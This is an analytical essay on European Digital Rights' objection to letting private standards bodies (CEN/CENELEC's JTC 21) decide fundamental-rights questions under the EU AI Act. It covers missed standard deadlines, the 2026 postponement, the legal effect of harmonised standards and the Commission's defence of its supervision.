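# EDRi's objection to settling fundamental-rights questions in technical standards under the EU AI Act

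## How the AI Act relies on technical standards, and why they are late

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used in ways the Act lists as risky for health, safety or fundamental rights, such as in recruitment, policing or running critical infrastructure. The Act states those duties broadly and leaves the detail to technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards, and their members are the national standards bodies of European countries. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of organisations that campaign for privacy, free expression and other rights online, objects to this arrangement because it believes such bodies have neither the expertise nor the democratic mandate to decide what fundamental rights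 require.

EU lawyers use "fundamental rights" to mean the rights in the EU's Charter, which include privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and access to a court. How far EDRi is right depends partly on the standards' legal effect and partly on their content. CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for the standards. At the start of December 2026, only one of the standards the European Commission asked for had legal effect.

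### From a legal duty to a cited standard

Most of the Act's essential requirements, the broad duties that standards should make concrete, are in Articles 9 to 15. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, transparency towards deployers (the organisations that use a system), human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, to run a quality management system. This means having written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, handling data, managing risk and reporting serious incidents. The Article 17 duty is the easiest to follow through the standardisation process because it is the only one that has completed it.

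The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal Commission decision asking standards bodies to write particular standards. CEN and CENELEC may refuse such requests, but they accepted the one for the AI Act. They assigned the drafting to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and they join by applying to a national standards body, according to the European Commission's public guidance on AI standards. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors. They comment on whether a draft fits the Act but leave the writing to the experts.

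In the autumn of 2025, CEN and CENELEC opened a public enquiry on the quality-management draft. Anyone in a member country can comment at that stage, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows JTC 21 on behalf of workers. The national bodies also vote, and they rejected the draft. It fell short on both the number of members in favour and the population they represent, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The project editor proposed an answer to the comments, and JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March for the points still in dispute.

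A formal vote followed and closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue page *Artificial intelligence*. At the end of July, CEN and CENELEC announced the finished standard, EN 18286, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

A standard published by the standards bodies has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission first checks that the text meets the Act's requirements, with the help of an annex in which the drafters match each clause to the legal requirement it covers. It cited EN 18286 in October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which applied from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

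Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal duties the standard covers. This presumption of conformity starts on the day of publication, a general rule that the European Commission (2026) restated in January in a decision on medical devices. In its AI guidance, the Commission describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authority now has to disprove conformity. EN 18286 deals with a provider's procedures, so following it creates no presumption that the training data are representative or that a human can in fact overrule the system.

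Companies can ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance another way. Few will want to, since they would bear the cost and legal risk of working out for themselves what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" requires. Under Article 43, providers of certain biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must bring in an outside assessor.

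### A method from product safety

This arrangement predates the AI Act. Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to write technical detail into directives, so they had to agree unanimously on dimensions and test methods for each product. In May 1985 they adopted what became known as the New Approach, under which statutes would state the essential safety aims and standards bodies would write the specifications. Using those specifications would remain voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that products made to them were safe. Toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices came under rules of this kind.

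The AI Act applies this method to fundamental rights. An engineer can measure the load at which a lift cable breaks, but courts decide case by case whether a gap between the rejection rates of male and female job applicants is unlawful discrimination, because that depends on the reasons for the gap. Staff at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, wrote *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* shortly after the Act was adopted. The paper suggests existing product-safety standards as a model for risk management but lists fundamental rights among the elements that drafters would have to add.

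In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though it is voluntary and written by private bodies. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over stone fill containing pyrite, which had damaged a youth centre in Dublin, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether EU judges could interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that they could, because the Commission initiates the work on a standard, manages and monitors it, and gives the result its legal effect by publishing the reference. On that reasoning, the Commission has to supervise the making of a standard and cannot simply receive the finished text.

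The same line of cases extended to public access in March 2024, when the Court ruled, in a case brought by the non-profit groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that an overriding public interest justifies the disclosure of harmonised standards. How well the Commission supervises the work on AI standards remains contested. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on its supervision in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

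Lawmakers also allowed the Commission to act without the standards bodies. Under Article 41 of the Act, it may adopt common specifications, technical rules of its own that carry the same presumption of conformity, if two conditions are met. First, its request for standards must have failed in one of four ways: no standards body accepted it, the standards were late, they do not comply with the request, or they "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirement, with none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on the text. Lawmakers therefore foresaw that standards might fail to address rights adequately, and they gave a public authority the power to step in. The Commission has been reluctant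 to use that power, although CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline.

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission issued its first request, C(2023)3215, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It asked for standards on ten subjects by April 2025. Eight follow the Act's essential requirements, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity counted as three subjects and technical documentation left out. The other two are quality management and conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law before it goes on the market. The Commission already described standards in this request as a means of protecting fundamental rights as well as safety. According to the JRC, it also demanded measures to involve small firms and societal groups alongside large companies.

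The European Commission replaced the earlier request on 23 June 2025 with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871. The new request keeps the ten subjects and brings the wording into line with the Act as adopted. Its second annex requires the standards to help eliminate or minimise risks to Charter rights that arise from a system's design and development. The standards must also contain, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria and methods for testing compliance. Risk has the same meaning as in the Act, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition is familiar from machine certification but awkward for a right such as privacy, because people can disagree about what the harm is before anyone estimates its probability.

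Under the decision, CEN and CENELEC "shall gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection, but the Commission left them to decide what counts as relevant, how many such experts to include and how much say to give them. The requirements on participation are more demanding, at least on paper. CEN and CENELEC must report every three months on how they have secured the effective participation of small firms and societal stakeholders, and on how they have kept the drafts in conformity with fundamental-rights law. The Commission also wanted public authorities involved at every stage, partly to avoid objections once a standard was finished. The standards bodies must therefore make an effort and account for it, but the decision sets no minimum share of seats for anyone and gives no rights body a veto.

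### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

In September 2024, well before the first deadline, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of significant delays. The JRC said the main difficulty was reaching agreement, because committee members often struggled to settle which new projects to start and what each should cover, to the point of "testing the limits of decision-making processes". In its 2025 decision, the Commission attributed the delay to the technical complexity and novelty of the subject matter.

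JTC 21 probably also lost time because it had begun work from a draft law and then had to adjust to the final one, and because it often could not adopt existing international standards. Those standards mostly help an organisation protect its own objectives, whereas the Act protects the people on whom a system is used. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, whose aims and definitions do not match Article 17. JTC 21 therefore had to write much of the material from scratch, by consensus among a large and mixed group. The Commission had asked for this wide participation, and critics want more of it, but it slows the work.

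CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards. The new request of June 2025 gave them ten more weeks, until 31 August, and they missed that date too. In October 2025 they moved their target to late 2026 and adopted exceptional measures to speed up drafting, including permission to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The quality-management draft failed its enquiry but still went to a vote. When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, Commission officials stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

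That same week the Commission proposed to change the law. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies faced having to meet them without standards to follow. The proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with final dates by which they would apply regardless. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the duties were originally due to begin.

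For systems in the uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and policing, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation 2026/1744*, 2026, recital 2). In the commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argued that the EU had only gained more time.

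The postponement also bears on EDRi's objection. Parliament and the Council delayed the Act's main protections for people partly because private committees had not finished their work. Although the standards are legally voluntary, lawmakers treated them almost as a precondition for applying those protections.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one standard, EN 18286, has been cited and the rest are still in development. The standards' current titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. The planned publication dates come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

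| Subject of the request | Standard or draft | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, with national comment periods between May and November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry stage from 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Part 1 at enquiry stage from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
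| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) | In development |
| Accuracy, robustness | A further part of the prEN 18229 series | Working-group draft finished early 2026; in development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

JTC 21 has published other documents, including a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but the Commission has cited none of them under the Act. An international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may also come to support part of the record-keeping duty.

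The draft closest to EDRi's concern is prEN 18228, on risk management. Article 9 requires providers to identify the foreseeable risks that a system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them to an acceptable level. The draft was open for comment in Finland from 10 May to 9 July, according to the national standards body, SFS (2026), and in Germany from 11 September to 11 November, according to its counterpart, DIN (2026). The scope statement published by DIN says that the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If the final text keeps this approach, each provider will decide how much risk to a right is acceptable for its own product, because neither the legislature nor JTC 21 will have set a limit. An authority that disagrees with a provider's decision will have to show why.

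The schedule is tight even after the postponement. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the first part of prEN 18229 is due to be published, so the Commission will have to extend the request or issue another. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal about two and a half months after it was published. At the same pace, the first part of prEN 18229 would be cited in mid-August 2027, about fifteen weeks before providers' duties begin. This assumes that the draft does not fail its enquiry, as the draft on quality management did.

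## EDRi's argument and the groups and scholars who share it

EDRi began objecting to the role of standards bodies while the Act was still a draft. It wrote a short paper, *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, with ANEC, an EU-funded organisation that represents consumers in standard-setting, and the European Disability Forum, an umbrella group for disability organisations. The paper has no date but is probably from spring 2022, because it describes the Commission's Standardisation Strategy, published on 2 February 2022 (European Commission, 2023), as new, and EDRi (2022) released a companion paper on legal redress that May. It follows the Commission's April 2021 proposal. The articles it cites on risk management, data and standards kept their numbers in the final Act, but the draft's "user" became the "deployer".

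The argument builds on *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement that 114 civil society organisations issued on 30 November 2021. EDRi drafted it with nine other groups. By May 2022 it had 123 signatories, according to EDRi's *Civil society reacts to European Parliament AI Act draft Report* (2022). One of the statement's nine goals concerns standards. The signatories complained that the draft Act would hand "key political and legal decisions about AI" to opaque private bodies where industry had most of the influence. They wanted legislators to keep control of everything that was not purely technical, including how to deal with bias.

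### What the paper claims

The paper makes several distinct claims, each of which calls for a different remedy. On competence, EDRi and its co-authors say that fundamental rights are "clearly beyond the expertise and remit" of standards bodies, whose skill lies in describing how to carry out other people's decisions. If expertise were the only problem, CEN and CENELEC could recruit human-rights lawyers, and the Commission's 2025 request tells them to gather such expertise.

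The paper separately complains that companies, including multinationals whose interests do not fully match EU values, dominate the standards bodies. Outsiders need money and time to learn the procedures and attend the meetings. Civil society is weakest at national level, which matters because the national bodies cast the votes. More funding and seats would partly address this complaint.

The paper's claim about democracy is its strongest because neither remedy would answer it. A committee of excellent lawyers, with equal numbers from industry and civil society, would still have no mandate from voters to decide how much unequal treatment the law should tolerate. EDRi wants legislators to make such decisions and to write the Act's requirements in enough detail to remove political and legal ambiguity. Parliament could have written a more precise Act, but it could hardly have removed every question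 of interpretation, since courts judge discrimination case by case.

The paper also argues that many harms arise from how a system is used, which the provider cannot fully foresee. A program that ranks job applications may do little harm in a hospital where a recruiter reads every file, but a great deal in a warehouse business that automatically rejects the lower half. In a related amendment, EDRi and its allies accepted that a provider's conformity assessment might find a system's main technical faults, but called it "fundamentally ill-suited" to finding the risks of deployment. The same limit applies to any rule addressed to providers, even one that Parliament writes. EDRi therefore proposes that the deployer also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

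### Bias as the test case

EDRi cites Article 10(2)(f) of the draft Act as an example of a question that standards bodies should not settle. The article required an "examination in view of possible biases" in the data used to develop a system. For example, suppose an employer uses a recruitment system to fill 70 places, and 100 people apply from each of two groups.

| Illustration | First group | Second group |
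|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Selected by a faultless system | 50 | 20 |
| Selected if both groups have the same rate | 35 | 35 |
| Qualified people rejected at the same rate | 15 | 0 |
| Unqualified people accepted at the same rate | 0 | 15 |

The faultless system makes no mistakes about individuals, yet applicants from the first group are two and a half times as likely to get a place. Equal selection rates would remove that gap, but a qualified person from the first group would then have a 70% chance of selection, while a qualified person from the second would be certain of it. Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, because the groups differ in the share of people who qualify. The employer could select every qualified applicant and keep the rates equal by taking 50 people from each group, but it would then need 100 places and would hire 30 unqualified people.

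Whether the system is faultless also depends on how the employer defines "qualified". If the employer counts years in similar posts, and other employers long kept the second group out of those posts, the figure of 20 reflects that earlier exclusion. The system would then be faultless only by a measure that is itself open to challenge.

A standard could require providers to calculate and record selection rates and error rates for each group, which would leave the legal verdict open. A standard that capped the gap in selection rates at ten percentage points would rule out the faultless system, and one that required equal treatment of qualified applicants would rule out equal selection rates. Either rule would settle a dispute about equality while looking like an ordinary test criterion. This supports EDRi's choice of example, and others have made the same point. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report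 by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, denies that defining bias or fairness is simply a technical matter.

Even recording rates raises a rights question, because a provider cannot calculate them without knowing who belongs to which group. The 2026 amendment to the Act widened the permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* accepts that detecting bias matters but calls the new permission worrying, since it could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. Legislators themselves made this trade-off between privacy and the ability to discover discrimination, as EDRi's argument requires, but EDRi dislikes the result.

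### Courts and the limits of delegation

Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions for somewhat different reasons. Gornet (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argues that standards can certify product safety but not compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and require a judicial decision. EDRi mostly contrasts standards bodies with legislators, whereas Gornet emphasises the role of the courts. The recruitment example supports Gornet's emphasis. Whether a selection rate of 50% against 20% is lawful depends partly on whether the employer needs a particular qualification for the job, which neither Parliament nor JTC 21 can know in advance. Gornet still thinks standards can help spread good practice.

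Galvagna also doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to interpret rights, in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Much of the paper covers ways to involve more of civil society in standardisation. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ho-Dac (2023) found that the draft Act and the draft standardisation request both tied standards to fundamental rights without explaining how the two should relate. Ho-Dac notes that lawyers do not usually analyse rights in the context of standardisation, but considers wide participation in it desirable.

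The complaint about delegation has a legal basis in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two private bodies to run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers under its own supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

In its inquiry into the AI standards, the European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. This comes close to the kind of power that, under *Meroni*, cannot be delegated to private bodies. A serious counterargument is that standards are voluntary and take effect only when the Commission cites them, so a public institution formally makes the decision. The Court relied on that public control in *James Elliott*. But the argument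 is weaker if the Commission only checks that each clause corresponds to an article of the Act, because a private committee has then in practice chosen between the faultless system and equal selection rates.

### What legislators adopted

Legislators did not adopt EDRi's central demand, which was to confine standards to technical performance, documentation and procedure. Article 40 of the adopted Act requires the Commission to request standards covering all the essential requirements, including risk management and data. Legislators did make the wording on bias more precise by requiring providers to look for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The text therefore refers to equality law for the meaning of bias, but it does not specify which of the outcomes in the recruitment example is acceptable.

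Legislators also narrowed the use of common specifications, the public alternative to harmonised standards. The draft would have let the Commission adopt them whenever it considered harmonised standards insufficient or saw a specific safety or rights concern to address. The adopted Article 41 makes them a last resort when a request for standards has failed. Common specifications would only partly satisfy EDRi's democratic claim. The Commission and representatives of national governments would answer for them, which is not true of JTC 21's standards, but Parliament would not vote on the text.

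The paper also asked legislators to delete the presumption in Article 42(1), but they kept it. Unlike the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, this one does not involve a standard. If a provider trains and tests a system on data reflecting the setting in which people will use it, authorities must presume that the system meets Article 10(4), the duty to take account of that setting. A recruitment tool trained on a firm's own past decisions could benefit from this even if those decisions were discriminatory. The damage should be limited, since the presumption does not cover the separate duties to examine data for bias and to use representative data. EDRi's paper does not explain why it singled out this clause, and removing it would have done little to change who decides what rights require.

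EDRi got the wording it wanted on participation, but no means of enforcing it. Article 40 directs participants in standardisation to seek "a balanced representation of interests" and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. The Council of the European Union was already working on such a clause in April 2022, in a draft that named industry, small firms, civil society and researchers. The adopted article lists this aim alongside others, such as investment, innovation and competitiveness, and reserves no seats for the data protection authorities and equality bodies that EDRi and its allies had named. Disabled people gained a firmer provision in Article 16, which obliges providers to make high-risk systems comply with two existing EU directives on accessibility.

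The largest success was Article 27, which requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The Commission's proposal had contained no such duty. The 2021 statement had called for one covering every deployer of every high-risk system, with the results in a public database. The adopted version mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys a recruitment system is exempt. EDRi had argued that the reliance on standards made these assessments necessary, so the exemption leaves a gap in recruitment, where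 bias is easiest to illustrate.

### EDRi's statements on the delay and on reform

EDRi has since said much more about the timing of standards than about what they may decide. In July 2025 it joined BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, and others in an open letter against delaying the Act. The letter had 43 signatories, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. In a submission of 14 October 2025, EDRi (2025) called standard-setting "a process outside the democratic control of the co-legislators". It warned that late standards could become a self-fulfilling prophecy for those who wanted a weaker Act, by serving as the reason to postpone it.

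About five weeks later the Commission proposed the postponement, citing the missing standards as a reason, as EDRi had predicted. The difficulty of reaching consensus on a new subject could explain most of the delay, so EDRi's correct prediction does not prove that anyone held up the drafting on purpose. ANEC (2025), which takes part in the work, reported inefficient management and "obfuscation" about what the standards had to contain, as well as technical complexity. It also argued against waiting for the standards, because they are voluntary aids and the law can apply without them.

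EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with eight other organisations, appeared in June, after negotiators had agreed on the postponement. It criticises the amendment for increasing the Act's reliance on future standards. Its main example is machinery, which legislators moved from the Act's general rules for high-risk systems into a separate framework. Standards that nobody has yet written are supposed to connect the two. Machinery law deals with physical safety, and EDRi fears it will miss systems that set the pace of work or monitor staff.

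In the same document, EDRi welcomes the survival of Article 27 but sees a new weakness in it. Deployers may now refer to their data protection impact assessment, which privacy law already requires, where it meets the same requirements. EDRi worries that some will submit only that assessment, although a system can harm people through its design or automation without misusing personal data.

Neither document from 2026 repeats the demand to keep rights questions out of standards. In the post that accompanied the joint position, EDRi even lists standards among the "crucial implementation tools" on which it wanted timely work. This is understandable in a campaign to stop a delay, but it makes it harder for EDRi to argue, as the earlier paper did, that half of the standards' subject matter should not be in them.

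EDRi acknowledged in its paper that the whole European system of standard-setting needed reform but left the subject aside. The consumer groups BEUC and ANEC commissioned a study of it from Hans Micklitz, a law professor at the European University Institute. BEUC's *New study on the role of standards in EU digital policy legislation* gives the definition of unwanted bias as an example of a question that such a reform must address. Micklitz wanted a clear line between what needs legislation and what standards bodies may decide, and suggested a "Standardisation Governance Act" to help draw it. According to the study's acknowledgements (ANEC and BEUC, 2023), he interviewed people in the Commission, the standards bodies, business and consumer groups.

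ANEC and BEUC took up the idea in *For a Standardisation Governance Act* (2024). They want to keep the existing system, which they credit with more than 3,600 harmonised standards in three decades. But they propose to rewrite the EU regulation that governs it so that legislators cannot delegate lawmaking to standards bodies and certain fields are closed to standards altogether. On the page that introduces the paper, BEUC complains of "a lack of boundaries" around what standards may cover. The proposal is useful because officials would have to ask whether a subject was fit for a standard before they requested one, instead of discovering the political question in a finished draft.

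The Commission proposed its own replacement for that regulation on 6 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it presented the plan chiefly as a way to produce standards faster and involve smaller firms. The plan would cut the average time from six years to four and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform. During the revision, ANEC has campaigned under the slogan "Standards must not decide fundamental rights", which is also the argument of the 2022 paper.

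### Rights outside the standards, or inside them?

The 2022 paper appears to contradict itself. It says that fundamental rights should not be subject to technical standardisation, but a few paragraphs later it calls for standards that build in security, privacy, data protection and accessibility. Privacy and data protection are Charter rights. The paper also recommends including civil society and data protection authorities on the committees, which would seem unnecessary if the committees dealt only with technical matters.

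Part of this disappears if one separates deciding what a right requires from describing how to deliver it. For accessibility, legislators made the political decision in EU directives that require public websites to be accessible. Engineers turned part of that duty into measurements in the European standard EN 301 549, such as a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Some data protection duties, such as securing stored records, can be handled the same way. Bias cannot, at least for now, because no legislator or court has laid down a general rule for choosing between the two ways of filling the 70 places.

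The demand for seats on the committees makes most sense as a fallback in case standards were not strictly limited to technical matters, though the paper lists the two demands together and never calls this one a fallback. Civil society would have some work to do even on a purely technical committee, since someone has to notice when a test criterion contains a judgement about equality, but the allies' later actions fit the fallback reading better. After legislators declined to confine standards to technical matters, ANEC supported civil society experts in JTC 21. Its partners in that work produced a fundamental rights checklist for commenting on the drafts, according to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, as ETUC reported.

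Each rights group that takes part in standard-setting makes it easier for the standards bodies to say that they have heard society's views, and harder for EDRi's side to argue that the decision should be made elsewhere. Taking part and trying to limit what standards decide can also lead to conflicting demands on a draft. A standard that said nothing about acceptable harm to rights would respect the limits EDRi asked for in 2022, but would probably do badly against a checklist designed to find out whether the standard protects those rights.

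The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, shows why leaving a question out of a standard may not be enough. JTC 21 lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. It thereby avoids a judgement that EDRi did not want it to make, but leaves that judgement to the company selling the product, whereas EDRi wanted Parliament to make it. The effect depends largely on how much of Article 9 is listed as covered in the standard's annex. If only the procedural parts were listed, a provider that followed the standard would still have to satisfy the authorities that the remaining risk to people's rights was acceptable.

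## The answer of the Commission and the standards bodies

The fullest defence of the system is a letter of 12 February 2026, in which the European Commission answered thirteen questions from the European Ombudsman. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained that the work on AI standards was neither open nor accountable, and the Ombudsman wanted to know how the Commission supervised it. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, signed the letter.

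### Who decides what

The Commission defends the arrangement as a division of labour in which legislators set the duties, standards bodies write technical means of meeting them, and the Commission decides whether the result is good enough to cite. On this view, JTC 21 proposes a method, which the Commission may refuse and companies may ignore, but never decides what a right requires. If the arrangement works like this, it answers much of EDRi's democratic objection, because elected legislators make the political choices and a public institution checks the committee's work.

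The European Commission used to describe its role more modestly, writing in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with *James Elliott*, where the Court had relied on the Commission's control over standards. The Commission answered that the quotation was incomplete because it had also mentioned its power to refuse a standard. It accepted responsibility for "detailed monitoring" of the work and for assessing the finished text, but it still maintains that it may not interfere in technical content if a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law.

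It also listed improvements made since the 2016 ruling, including guidance for officials on when to cite a standard. The Commission now publishes citations in the legislation series of the Official Journal instead of among the notices, which makes it easier to see who is responsible for them. The list also includes the Commission's handbook on standardisation, although the edition it refers to dates from 2015.

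### From the request to the formal objection

The European Commission's supervision starts with its standardisation request, in which it tells CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Seven officials from the Commission's digital department then observe the drafting, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the application of the Act. They point out faults that would later prevent a standard from being cited in the Official Journal, but they have no vote.

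In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials from the digital department and the JRC reviewed every draft. The main problems they found were with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission mentioned no problem with how the drafts treated any particular right, though the drafts may have been too unfinished for such a problem to appear.

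The Commission took the exercise to confirm that its staff could carry out the final review. When asked about their expertise, it listed knowledge of AI and standardisation, with support from the JRC, but did not mention specialists in equality or fundamental-rights law. The Commission employs such lawyers elsewhere and could call on them, but it did not include them in the review it described. EDRi's doubt about competence therefore applies to the reviewers too.

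The officials worked from a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for use by outside consultants. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it would base its final assessment on the same list. Under the checklist, a standard should be consistent with EU law but avoid interpreting it. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that compliance can be verified objectively. Requirements should concern the product and its design, not the company's competence or resources.

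The criterion against interpreting the law is probably the Commission's best answer to EDRi, because it comes close to the limit that EDRi asked for in 2022. Applied strictly, it would stop JTC 21 from capping the gap between two groups' selection rates in recruitment, since the Act contains no such cap. But this criterion is hard to reconcile with the one on arbitrary choices. A standard that only requires providers to record selection rates avoids interpreting equality law, but it leaves each provider to decide how large a gap to tolerate. A cap would remove that freedom by interpreting the law. Drafters may therefore have to give up one of the two criteria when they address bias. In its draft on risk management, JTC 21 has so far given up the criterion on arbitrary choices by letting the provider decide which levels of risk are acceptable.

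The criterion about products also fits the AI Act badly. Article 17 regulates how a company works, so a standard supporting it has to set requirements for the company's procedures. The criterion would rule out such requirements if officials took it literally.

If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, arguing that the standard does not entirely satisfy the law. The Commission, not Parliament, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, and companies may already be relying on the standard by then. EDRi wanted Parliament to settle fundamental-rights questions at the outset, so the objection procedure is a weak substitute.

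### The standard the Commission turned down

The supervision has had at least one substantial result. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of its concept of risk and its overall objective. As the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory a year earlier, ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

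Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects several hundred disabled applicants a year. Few of them will learn why and fewer will sue, so the company that sells the system could reasonably rate the risk to itself as small, even though the harm to the applicants is serious. A company that managed only risks to itself could run an excellent management system and still overlook the people whom Article 17 is meant to protect.

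The Commission refused an internationally agreed text on grounds that bear directly on rights, which is good evidence that its review is more than a formality. But the Act states whose risks count, so the Commission could justify that refusal by reading it. The Act does not specify whether to require equal selection rates or equal treatment of qualified applicants, so a reviewer could find either rule consistent with it, unless the reviewer enforced the ban on interpretation.

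The Brussels think tank CEPS saw this problem before the Act was adopted. In *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023), it expected standards to define when and how AI systems respect fundamental rights. If they do, checking the standards against the Act cannot settle the matter, because the Act leaves the definition to them. CEPS called for new forms of democratic accountability over standard-setting, such as more effective participation by civil society.

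Timing also weakens the Commission's power to refuse a standard. If it turned one down in the autumn of 2027, companies would face the December start date without it, and JTC 21 might need many months to write another. Officials would therefore have a strong reason to accept a defensible text, even if they would have chosen differently themselves. The observers in JTC 21 can reduce this risk by raising objections early, but they cannot insist on changes, because the Commission holds that the substance is for the standards bodies to decide.

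### Industry expertise and legal certainty

The Commission also has practical reasons for leaving the drafting to others. In January 2025 it called industry's majority among the participants a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it argued that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people with technical knowledge of the industry, and that private companies are the main users of the result. These companies want legal certainty. A small firm selling a recruitment tool in several countries has to satisfy several national authorities, and CEPS warned that these could interpret the Act differently. With a cited standard, the firm knows in advance what those authorities must presume to be enough. Job applicants may benefit too, if the standard sets a good test, because an authority can enforce a measurable rule more easily than a general phrase.

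Businesses want more from standards than proof of compliance. SMEunited, which lobbies for small firms and so has an interest in how much the rules cost them, stressed competitiveness in a press release published by EUbusiness as *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). It feared that small firms' role in standardisation would shrink to supporting EU legislation. Competitiveness is a legitimate commercial aim, but it differs from protecting the people on whom a system is used.

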